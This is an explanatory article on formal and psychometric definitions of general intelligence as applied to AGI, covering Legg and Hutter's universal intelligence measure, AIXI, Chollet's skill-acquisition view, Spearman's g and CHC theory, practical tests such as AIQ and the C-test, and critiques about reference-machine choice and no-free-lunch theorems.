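# Formal and psychometric definitions of general intelligence applied to AGI

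## What does it mean to define AGI by a theory of intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the wide range of mental tasks people handle, as opposed to AI for a single job such as playing chess. People roughly agree on that, but they disagree about how wide the range has to be, how well the system has to perform and what would count as evidence, so they apply the term to very different things. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes a technical term whose meaning has slipped. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an AGI era. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

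Many of the best-known definitions of AGI are based on work or money. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), does not specify which tasks count or what "most" means. Surveys of experts often use a similar standard, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which AGI would require $100 billion in profits. These definitions have the advantage of focusing on effects that people care about. But whether a system counts as AGI then depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms adopt new tools, and a company could cross a profit threshold without changing its model.

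Proponents of a second family of definitions first say what intelligence is, then ask whether a machine has it, or how much. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Theories of intelligence come mainly from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot calculate, and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests.

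### The formal tradition

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealized machine that can run any program. Later theorists could then treat every kind of problem, whether a chess game, a maze or a conversation, as a program that responds to what the problem-solver does. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used this approach to formalize an idea from psychology. They looked for what most definitions of human intelligence shared and settled on an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

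The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a person, a program, or a rat in a maze. The environment takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers for how well things are going. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, so always guessing "one" is the best policy. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads show 81% of the time, and a player who keeps track of the results will soon switch to guessing "two".

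Legg and Hutter used reward instead of instructions because they did not want to assume that every machine understands language. A dog, for example, cannot follow an explanation of what its trainer wants, but it can learn from treats. One drawback, which they acknowledge in discussing animal tests, is that a poor score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

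A "wide range" of environments needs some rule for how much each one matters. Legg and Hutter's rule uses program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is its length, and *U* is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a trillion coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

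Ordinary intelligence tests favor rules that can be described briefly. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

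Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also builds on the mathematics of program length, but he objects to scoring performance alone. He argues that a developer can give a system high skill at a task by writing the solution into it or by supplying unlimited training data. In his example, a lookup table matches the current situation to the most similar one on record. With enough recorded examples, it could master any video game while having almost no capacity to deal with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

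### The psychometric tradition

Psychologists approached intelligence through data on schoolchildren. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on six measures: classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent, and the ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations among the measures were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French.

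Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such a pattern by a few underlying abilities. Take the simplest case, a single ability that every test draws on to some degree. That degree is the test's loading. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.95 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music:

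| Pair of subjects | Product of loadings | Correlation in Spearman's data |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and English | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Classics and music | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| English and mathematics | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| English and music | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics and music | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Four numbers reproduce six correlations to within 0.04. Spearman reached the same idea by a different calculation, and the common ability became known as the g factor, or *g*.

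Spearman's main series covered only 22 boys. He argued that correlations this large would almost never arise by chance in a group of that size, but he also wrote that his law needed a "much vaster corroborative basis". He noticed an exception when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, where about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that language. Closely related tasks share something beyond *g*, and later psychologists used that observation to add layers of abilities to their models.

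*Binet's Error* describes nearly a century of argument, still unresolved, over whether *g* is a real property of minds or a product of the statistics. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and factor analysis would yield a "physical fitness" factor, but nobody would conclude that a fit person can cope on the surface of Venus. In his view, *g* reflects generality across the tasks humans do, which is much narrower than generality across all possible tasks.

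In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is the ability to see relations between things, familiar or not. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement that a person built up in some field using fluid ability and can now use without it. In a 1941 letter Cattell compared it to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once grew. A retired bookkeeper may spot an error in a ledger at a glance but do worse than a teenager on an unfamiliar puzzle.

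Donald Hebb, the neuropsychologist who received that letter, had a strong claim to the idea. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, concludes from their correspondence that Cattell adapted and renamed Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B", although Cattell maintained later in life that he had reached the idea independently. Hebb had been testing people after brain surgery. He wrote that after an injury an adult might have a superior vocabulary but a seven-year-old's memory for designs, and he thought a single overall score was useless for such patients.

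John Carroll's 1993 survey put these findings into one structure, with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the survey as a synthesis of hundreds of published data sets. The name Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory came later, and it suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, explains that the test author Richard Woodcock proposed the label in 1999 as a convenience for teams developing intelligence tests. John Horn, Cattell's former student, rejected *g*, while Carroll accepted it but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both men, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. He also co-authored the AGI definition by Hendrycks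 and colleagues, which scores an AI system against a well-educated adult on ten abilities derived from CHC work.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that the AI debate about general intelligence has made little reference to psychometrics. This is truer of the arguments over language models and their benchmark scores than of the theorists. Legg and Hutter review the work of Spearman and Cattell before building their own measure, and Chollet maps his distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it onto crystallized and fluid intelligence.

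### What people are testing when they test an AI system

Most of the systems whose status as AGI is now disputed are large language models combined with other software. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. If the collection includes a book of riddles, the model may later solve those riddles from something close to memory, and a tester who does not know this will mistake recall for reasoning.

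Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. A person will probably fail to multiply 47 by 86 in one second but succeed with a minute and a pencil. Likewise, a model can do much better when it can write out long reasoning before it answers, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much time and computation the model used.

The harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It can have a very large effect on the model's test scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, which evaluated the model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

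That gap matters to anyone who wants to forecast AGI. A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event, usually by a given date, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for settling it. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" is not yet usable because two honest judges could look at the same system in 2030 and answer differently. "Will a model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" is more precise, but Astra's results would settle it as yes with one harness and no with the other, so the criteria also have to specify the harness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to differences in definition. For example, two forecasters who expect the same events could give dates of 2027 and 2040 because they define AGI differently.

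### Four questions for any definition

The term "human-level" does not settle which tasks count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ widely in education, culture and tools, and that no standard set of tasks exists on which to compare a machine with them. Legg and Hutter's definition includes every computable environment, Chollet's includes only tasks within human experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues' includes only the abilities that psychologists test in people.

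The overall score depends on how the abilities are weighted. A system with full marks on five of ten abilities and zero on the rest scores 50% under equal weights, but 80% if those five carry four-fifths of the weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weight each ability equally, at 10%. Legg and Hutter base the weights on program length, having observed that the weights in human intelligence tests depend partly on the culture and theoretical views of the people who design them.

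Most intelligence tests measure what a person can already do rather than how well they learn. Legg and Hutter call these tests static. Someone who learns well but has had little schooling will do badly on them. A pretrained language model presents the opposite problem, because it has been trained on more material than any person could study and its score may overstate its ability to learn. A dynamic test would give the subject a series of problems with feedback and measure the improvement, but such tests are costly and rare.

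Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because its definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every object. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are presenting a definition, leaving practical tests to later work, much as mathematicians define a random sequence although no finite set of checks can prove a sequence random. Hendrycks and colleagues instead specify tasks that anyone can assess by hand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions this approach because repeatable procedures do not show that a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine. For example, a person who repeats a list of digits has to remember them, whereas a language model may have the list in its input.

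## How does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure work?

Universal intelligence sums up an agent's performance in a single number. Legg and Hutter define it using a record of what happens in each environment, a score for that record, a set of environments, and a rule for combining the scores.

### Building the formula

The agent and the environment take turns, with the agent choosing an action from a fixed list and the environment returning an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Given everything that has happened so far, the agent, π, has a probability for each possible next action, and the environment, μ, has a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The agent can use any method to choose its actions.

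An agent's score in one environment depends on the relative weight of early and late reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, usually handles this by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant factor below 1 for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as about 0.42. Legg and Hutter decided against a fixed factor because it limits how far ahead an agent plans, here to about 20 cycles, and whatever the factor, some task will require planning further ahead.

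Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One environment might pay up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Another might pay nothing for a thousand cycles and then up to 1 all at once. The balance between early and late reward is then a feature of each environment, and no general discount is necessary. The value of agent π in environment μ is its expected total reward:

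$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward in cycle *i*, and 𝔼 stands for the average over all the ways the interaction could go.

The set includes every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. A wider set would contain environments that nobody could run on a computer, and most of those would have no pattern for an agent to learn. The set still includes random environments, such as a series of fair coin flips, because a very short program can calculate the probability of each side even though no program can predict the flips. Legg and Hutter also point out that no known law of physics violates this restriction.

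There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each one gets a weight of 2 to the power of −*K*(μ), where *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and every extra bit of complexity therefore halves the weight. Imagine someone who writes programs by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on a particular two-bit program is 1 in 4, and for a particular ten-bit program it is about 1 in 1,000. The weight is the chance that the shortest program for an environment would turn up in this way. Universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum:

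$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The weights add up to no more than 1, and neither can any value exceed 1, so the total lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

This rule is the opposite of the one exams usually follow, which gives more credit for harder questions. The justification starts from the fact that an agent has seen only part of its environment, and many explanations fit what it has seen. The agent can choose among them using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

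Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player's choice more intelligent, because intelligence lies in taking the action most likely to succeed given the evidence. A measure should therefore reward agents, on average, for favoring simple explanations, and it does so if it gives simple environments more weight.

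The measure weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment. An environment's complexity depends on all of its behavior, including parts that never affect reward, whereas an environment is difficult if even the simplest good strategy is complicated. For example, an environment with thousands of interacting parts that always gives the maximum reward has a long program, yet doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

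*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging a decision maker across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favoring the simple ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a specialist and a general learner are tested in three environments with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. The specialist does perfectly in the most complex environment and badly in the others, while the general learner does fairly well in the two simpler ones and poorly in the third.

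| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Weighted | General learner's value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02500 | 0.6 | 0.15000 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.00625 | 0.5 | 0.03125 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1.0 | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.00020 |
| Total | | | 0.032 | | 0.181 |

The general learner scores more than five times as high. The specialist's perfect result adds less than 0.001 to its total, as much as it would gain by raising its value in the simplest environment from 0.1 to 0.104. With equal weights, the two agents would average 0.40 and 0.43, so the weights produce most of the gap.

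Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, thought the formula gave too much weight to simple environments. By their rough count, the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. A genius who was clumsy at trivial tasks would score poorly, and nearly all the interesting environments would share the remaining 5%.

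### Ranking agents, from random to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by comparing a few agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in one environment with a tiny weight and is useless in others. Both score below a simple learning agent that records the average reward that followed each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

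Adding memory and foresight improves this learner. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the learner never discovers this because it does not record its last action. A version that remembers the last two cycles does. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in the next cycle earns more than five times as much as two cycles of rest. An agent that maximizes only its next reward stays at the bottom, whereas one that maximizes the sum of its next two rewards learns to climb.

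These comparisons are informal arguments, since nobody can compute the scores, and Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually hard to rank this way. They are also unsure how people would rank. A person would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for signals from the human senses, so some learning algorithms might score higher.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, gives each one a probability based on its weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Suppose only two environments, of 2 and 4 bits, still fit, and both predicted the history with certainty. Their weights of 0.25 and 0.0625 translate into probabilities of 80% and 20%. Going left would earn 0.5 in the simpler environment and nothing in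 the other, for an expected reward of 0.40. Going right would earn 0.2 and 1.0 respectively, for an expected reward of 0.36, so AIXI goes left. The real calculation covers infinitely many environments and all possible futures, and no computer can carry it out.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, because Hutter first defined an ordering of agents that reflected AIXI's equations, and he and Legg then derived universal intelligence from that ordering. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that badly chosen starting weights can still prevent AIXI from eventually acting optimally in some computable environments, contrary to what researchers had conjectured. For example, an agent that begins almost certain that a lever is deadly will never pull it, so it will never find out that the lever gives a reward. Adding deliberate exploration can solve the problem.

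### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that finds good actions through an astronomically long search gets the same score as one that finds them immediately. Legg and Hutter intended this. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They respond in the same way to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. How the machine works doesn't matter to them if it succeeds across a huge range of environments.

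The formula favors agents that need little experience, because a fast learner collects more of the available reward. Unlike Chollet's definition, it does not count the knowledge an agent starts with against it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that the formula ignores computing time. If time doesn't matter, exhaustive search becomes an acceptable method, and building an intelligent system looks much easier than it is.

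The formula also gives human tasks no special status, since it weights chess, tax law and an arbitrary game with meaningless symbols by program length alone. No value of Υ marks the human level, so the definition cannot be used to decide whether a system is an AGI unless someone adds a threshold.

### From formula to test

Υ cannot be measured directly because *K* is uncomputable, there are infinitely many environments, and each interaction lasts forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that gets around all three problems. They replaced *K* with a version of Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. For example, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps has a Kt of 20, as does a 15-bit program that runs for 32 (2^5) steps. Their version counts the longest time an environment takes to respond, to avoid waits of hours between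 moves.

They also screened the environments, because many of the simplest ones give the same reward whatever the agent does and so can't be used to assess it. The test includes an environment only if the agent's actions can always still affect its reward. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environment must be balanced, meaning that random play earns zero on average.

The test then adapts to whoever takes it. It starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity rises or falls in proportion to the reward. From level 8, an average reward of 0.5 leads to level 10, and one of −0.5 leads to level 6. The time limit reaches one second after about 35 environments, which together last only about three seconds. A person can begin to respond from then on. A tester can stop at any moment and use the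 average reward so far as the score, hence the name "anytime test". The 2010 paper contains expected results for imagined agents but no experiment.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive rule, to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. In each of seven exercises, the player moves among three to nine connected cells. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards, respectively. The player has to work out which is which. People saw colored squares and neutral symbols on a screen, and the program got the contents of the cells as data.

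People earned 0.237 on average and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex. The conditions favored the program in some ways, because the researchers had tuned its settings by trying 400 combinations and could reset it between exercises, which they could not do with people. The study had 20 participants, too few to show that people and the program are equally good.

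Still, a test of general intelligence should separate people from a program that the researchers did not consider very intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was not general enough. They suspected that the cause was its preference for simple environments, which produces short repeating patterns and gives people little chance to use social skills or prior knowledge. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggested a narrower cause, which was that the environments followed simple random patterns that suit algorithms better than people. The result counts more against this test than against the 2007 formula, because the exercises came from one small family of games rather than the set of all programs.

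Legg and Veness stayed closer to the formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) uses environments that are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands. Long programs rarely come up, so simple environments already dominate the sample, and the score is a plain average:

$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of programs in the sample, *R*₁ is the total reward the agent earned in the first program, *R*₂ the total in the second, and so on. This method avoids having to work out the complexity of any environment, which can take a great deal of computation. The C-test, a 1998 test that asks for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran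 each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that a random agent would score zero.

They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes, then three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking of two agents can therefore depend on how long the tester lets them learn. MC-AIXI's score kept rising with more planning effort, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight.

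The experiment supports the formula as a way to rank small learning programs. It included no people, and it used a single reference machine with minor variations, although a different machine can change the ranking. Legg and Veness say that an experiment cannot confirm that an intelligence test is correct and can only show that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

### Developments since 2024

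*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses their measure as a theoretical reference point. It describes an AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that would outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. The report places both on a continuum of universal intelligence that ends with AIXI, but the researchers say they do not use the score literally, and they set no value of Υ for either.

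In the same report, Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison would either set AIXI against the model's architecture and training procedure together or start AIXI with the model's training data. Even then, a trained model could beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks grows very broad. They also consider limiting the measure to tasks that people care about or might come to care about. A strict limit would connect the score to human concerns, but many proofs of AIXI's optimality would no longer apply.

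Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions behind AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history. A best policy then exists if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future can change the value only slightly. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) extends the theory to quantum information.

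The 2007 framework assumes that agent and environment are strictly separate and exchange only signals. Of the framework's assumptions, this one matters most for real systems, because a real program runs on hardware that the environment can damage, and other programs may be able to predict or copy it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how AIXI fails when the agent is part of its own world, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that learn alongside other agents.

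Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revived the C-test with a language model as the reference machine. The programs are now prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length in bits depends on how unlikely its words are under the model, so a common phrase is short and an odd one is long. The running time is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. A 30-bit prompt that takes 1,024 tokens therefore has a Kt of 30 + log₂(1,024) = 40.

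One example is the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces the rest and is less complex than a list of the names. The test accepts a series only if every prompt of about the same complexity that generates it gives the same continuation. It would reject a, b, b, c, c, because "the *n*th letter *n* times" continues with c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" continues with d.

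Since each problem starts from a known answer, a fairly small model can check problems that much stronger models cannot solve. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, using a checking model with 14 billion parameters. Difficulty in bits predicted which problems the models would fail, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The test certified problems across a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability. Using a language model ties difficulty to human culture, which Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided in their 2007 formula. The test also remains one of prediction, because the model continues a sequence without acting on anything. This was Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the original C-test.

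## Can a measure of intelligence avoid favouring some tasks over others?

Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment and uses program length to set the weights, so nobody has to pick tasks by hand. But program length depends on the language. Sorting a list takes one command in a language with a built-in sort and a dozen lines in a language without one. In the formula, the reference machine serves as the language, so the weights depend on which machine someone chooses.

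### Two machines, two rankings

Legg and Hutter answer this worry with the invariance theorem, a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity. Take two universal computers, *U* and *V*. Since *V* is universal, some program *q* makes it imitate *U*. Anyone who wants *V* to produce an object *x* can feed it *q* followed by the shortest program for *x* on *U*, so

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + \ell(q)$$

The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the two complexities of *x* differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

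The constant hardly matters for a large object. A record of a trillion coin flips has a complexity of about a trillion bits on either machine, and the two values differ by perhaps a thousand bits. But a thousand bits is an enormous change for an environment whose program is five bits long, and environments with short programs get nearly all the weight in the formula. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a hundred extra bits cut it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter accept that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher.

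The earlier example of the specialist and the general learner shows that a small change of machine can change which tasks the measure favours. Suppose machine B has a built-in command for the environment the specialist has mastered, but needs a longer program for the environment that was simplest on machine A.

| Environment | Bits on machine A | Bits on machine B | Specialist's value | General learner's value |
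|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Score on machine A** | | | 0.032 | 0.181 |
| **Score on machine B** | | | 0.256 | 0.082 |

The specialist now scores three times as high as the learner, although neither agent has changed. The machines differ by at most 8 bits, the space typically used to store one letter of English text.

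### How bad a machine can be

Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out the worst cases in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They began with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, because its starting beliefs are the same weights used in the formula.

Their main construction makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule, such as "always press the left button". It uses a trap environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but permanently stops giving reward once the agent breaks it. It also uses a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program and therefore a high weight. In one version, the trap has a weight of 0.5 and all other environments together have 0.005, so AIXI starts out 99% sure that breaking the rule ends all reward. Breaking it can yield a reward of at most 1 in the remaining 1% of cases, so the expected reward is at most about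 0.01. If following the rule yields 0.3, AIXI follows it.

Experience never corrects the mistake, because as long as AIXI obeys, the trap produces exactly the observations that a normal environment would. AIXI therefore keeps assigning the trap a probability of 99%. Leike and Hutter apply this to a game of guessing the next bit in a sequence. A suitably chosen machine can lock AIXI into a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly, while coin flips would get half of them right on average.

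Pure prediction is much less vulnerable to a bad choice of reference machine, because a predictor sees the correct answer after every guess and so makes only a limited number of extra errors.

A second construction applies to agents with a fixed lifetime. The machine combines each action with a random bit before the environment receives it, so "left" and "right" are equally likely to arrive whatever the agent chose, and every policy does equally well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a machine that stops AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, from acting at all.

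The choice of machine can also change scores drastically. Suppose an environment gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. On a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

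A measure cannot rank agents without weighting environments. Without weights, one agent clearly beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, for either choice there is an environment that rewards it forever and punishes the other.

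These proofs show that bad choices of machine exist, so the formula's ranking of agents can depend on which machine someone chooses. Leike and Hutter call the machines in the proofs unnatural, and the proofs do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank a chess program and a language model differently.

### The search for a natural machine

One remedy is to allow only simple reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of a machine's internal states and symbols, which makes it hard to hide a trap or a chess program in its design. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they report that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice of machine. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, since Legg and Veness tried only minor variations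 on one machine.

A related idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that someone must then choose the standard machine, which raises the same problem. Their figures suggest that the limit on program length would also have to be very strict. In the trap construction, the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the good one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of the rule that the trap enforces, and "do nothing" is a very short rule.

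Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt, which was to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another. He considered a random walk from machine to machine, in which a step is more likely when a shorter program can make the current machine imitate the next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could be considered the natural ones. Müller proved that no stable pattern exists, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no solution in sight to the problem of choosing natural machines.

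### No free lunch

A more radical objection is that no learner can be general. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems of a given type, when every problem is weighted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997.

Suppose a forecaster sees the weather on two days and has to predict the third. Each day is either sunny or rainy, so there are eight possible three-day histories. One method predicts the same weather as on the second day, and another predicts the opposite.

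| Days 1 and 2 | Day 3 | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | Sun | Right | Wrong |
| Sun, sun | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Sun, rain | Sun | Wrong | Right |
| Sun, rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Rain, sun | Sun | Right | Wrong |
| Rain, sun | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Rain, rain | Sun | Wrong | Right |
| Rain, rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |

Every method is right four times out of eight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the general reason in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every history is equally likely, the days already seen carry no information about the next one. Every method is then wrong half the time when there are two possible answers, and 90% of the time when there are ten.

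The theorem assumes that all possibilities are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who assumed this would have to think the sky was as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation. It implies that the world is mostly noise, because almost all long strings of bits have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, since their formula never takes a uniform average.

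With unequal weights, the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies, and one prediction rule can beat another on average. Suppose "always sun" and "always rain" each get a weight of 1/4 because they are easy to describe, and the other six histories share the remaining half equally. "Same as yesterday" is then right two-thirds of the time, and the opposite rule one-third. But on a machine with a built-in command for alternation, "sun, rain, sun" and "rain, sun, rain" could get the 1/4 weights instead, which would swap the two results. The tasks favoured by a simplicity weighting therefore depend on the choice of machine.

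Lattimore and Hutter's formal guarantee is also modest. They prove that, under a simplicity weighting, some method does better than a coin flip on a fixed handful of items after seeing every other item in a huge collection. They call this result "extremely weak" because they do not show how much better the method does.

Their method of choosing the simplest rule that fits can also fail badly. Take the sixteen four-digit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its own first digit. A learner trained on only the first eight sees eight zeros as labels, adopts the rule "always 0", and gets the other eight wrong. If the training examples are chosen at random, the learner will very probably find the true rule.

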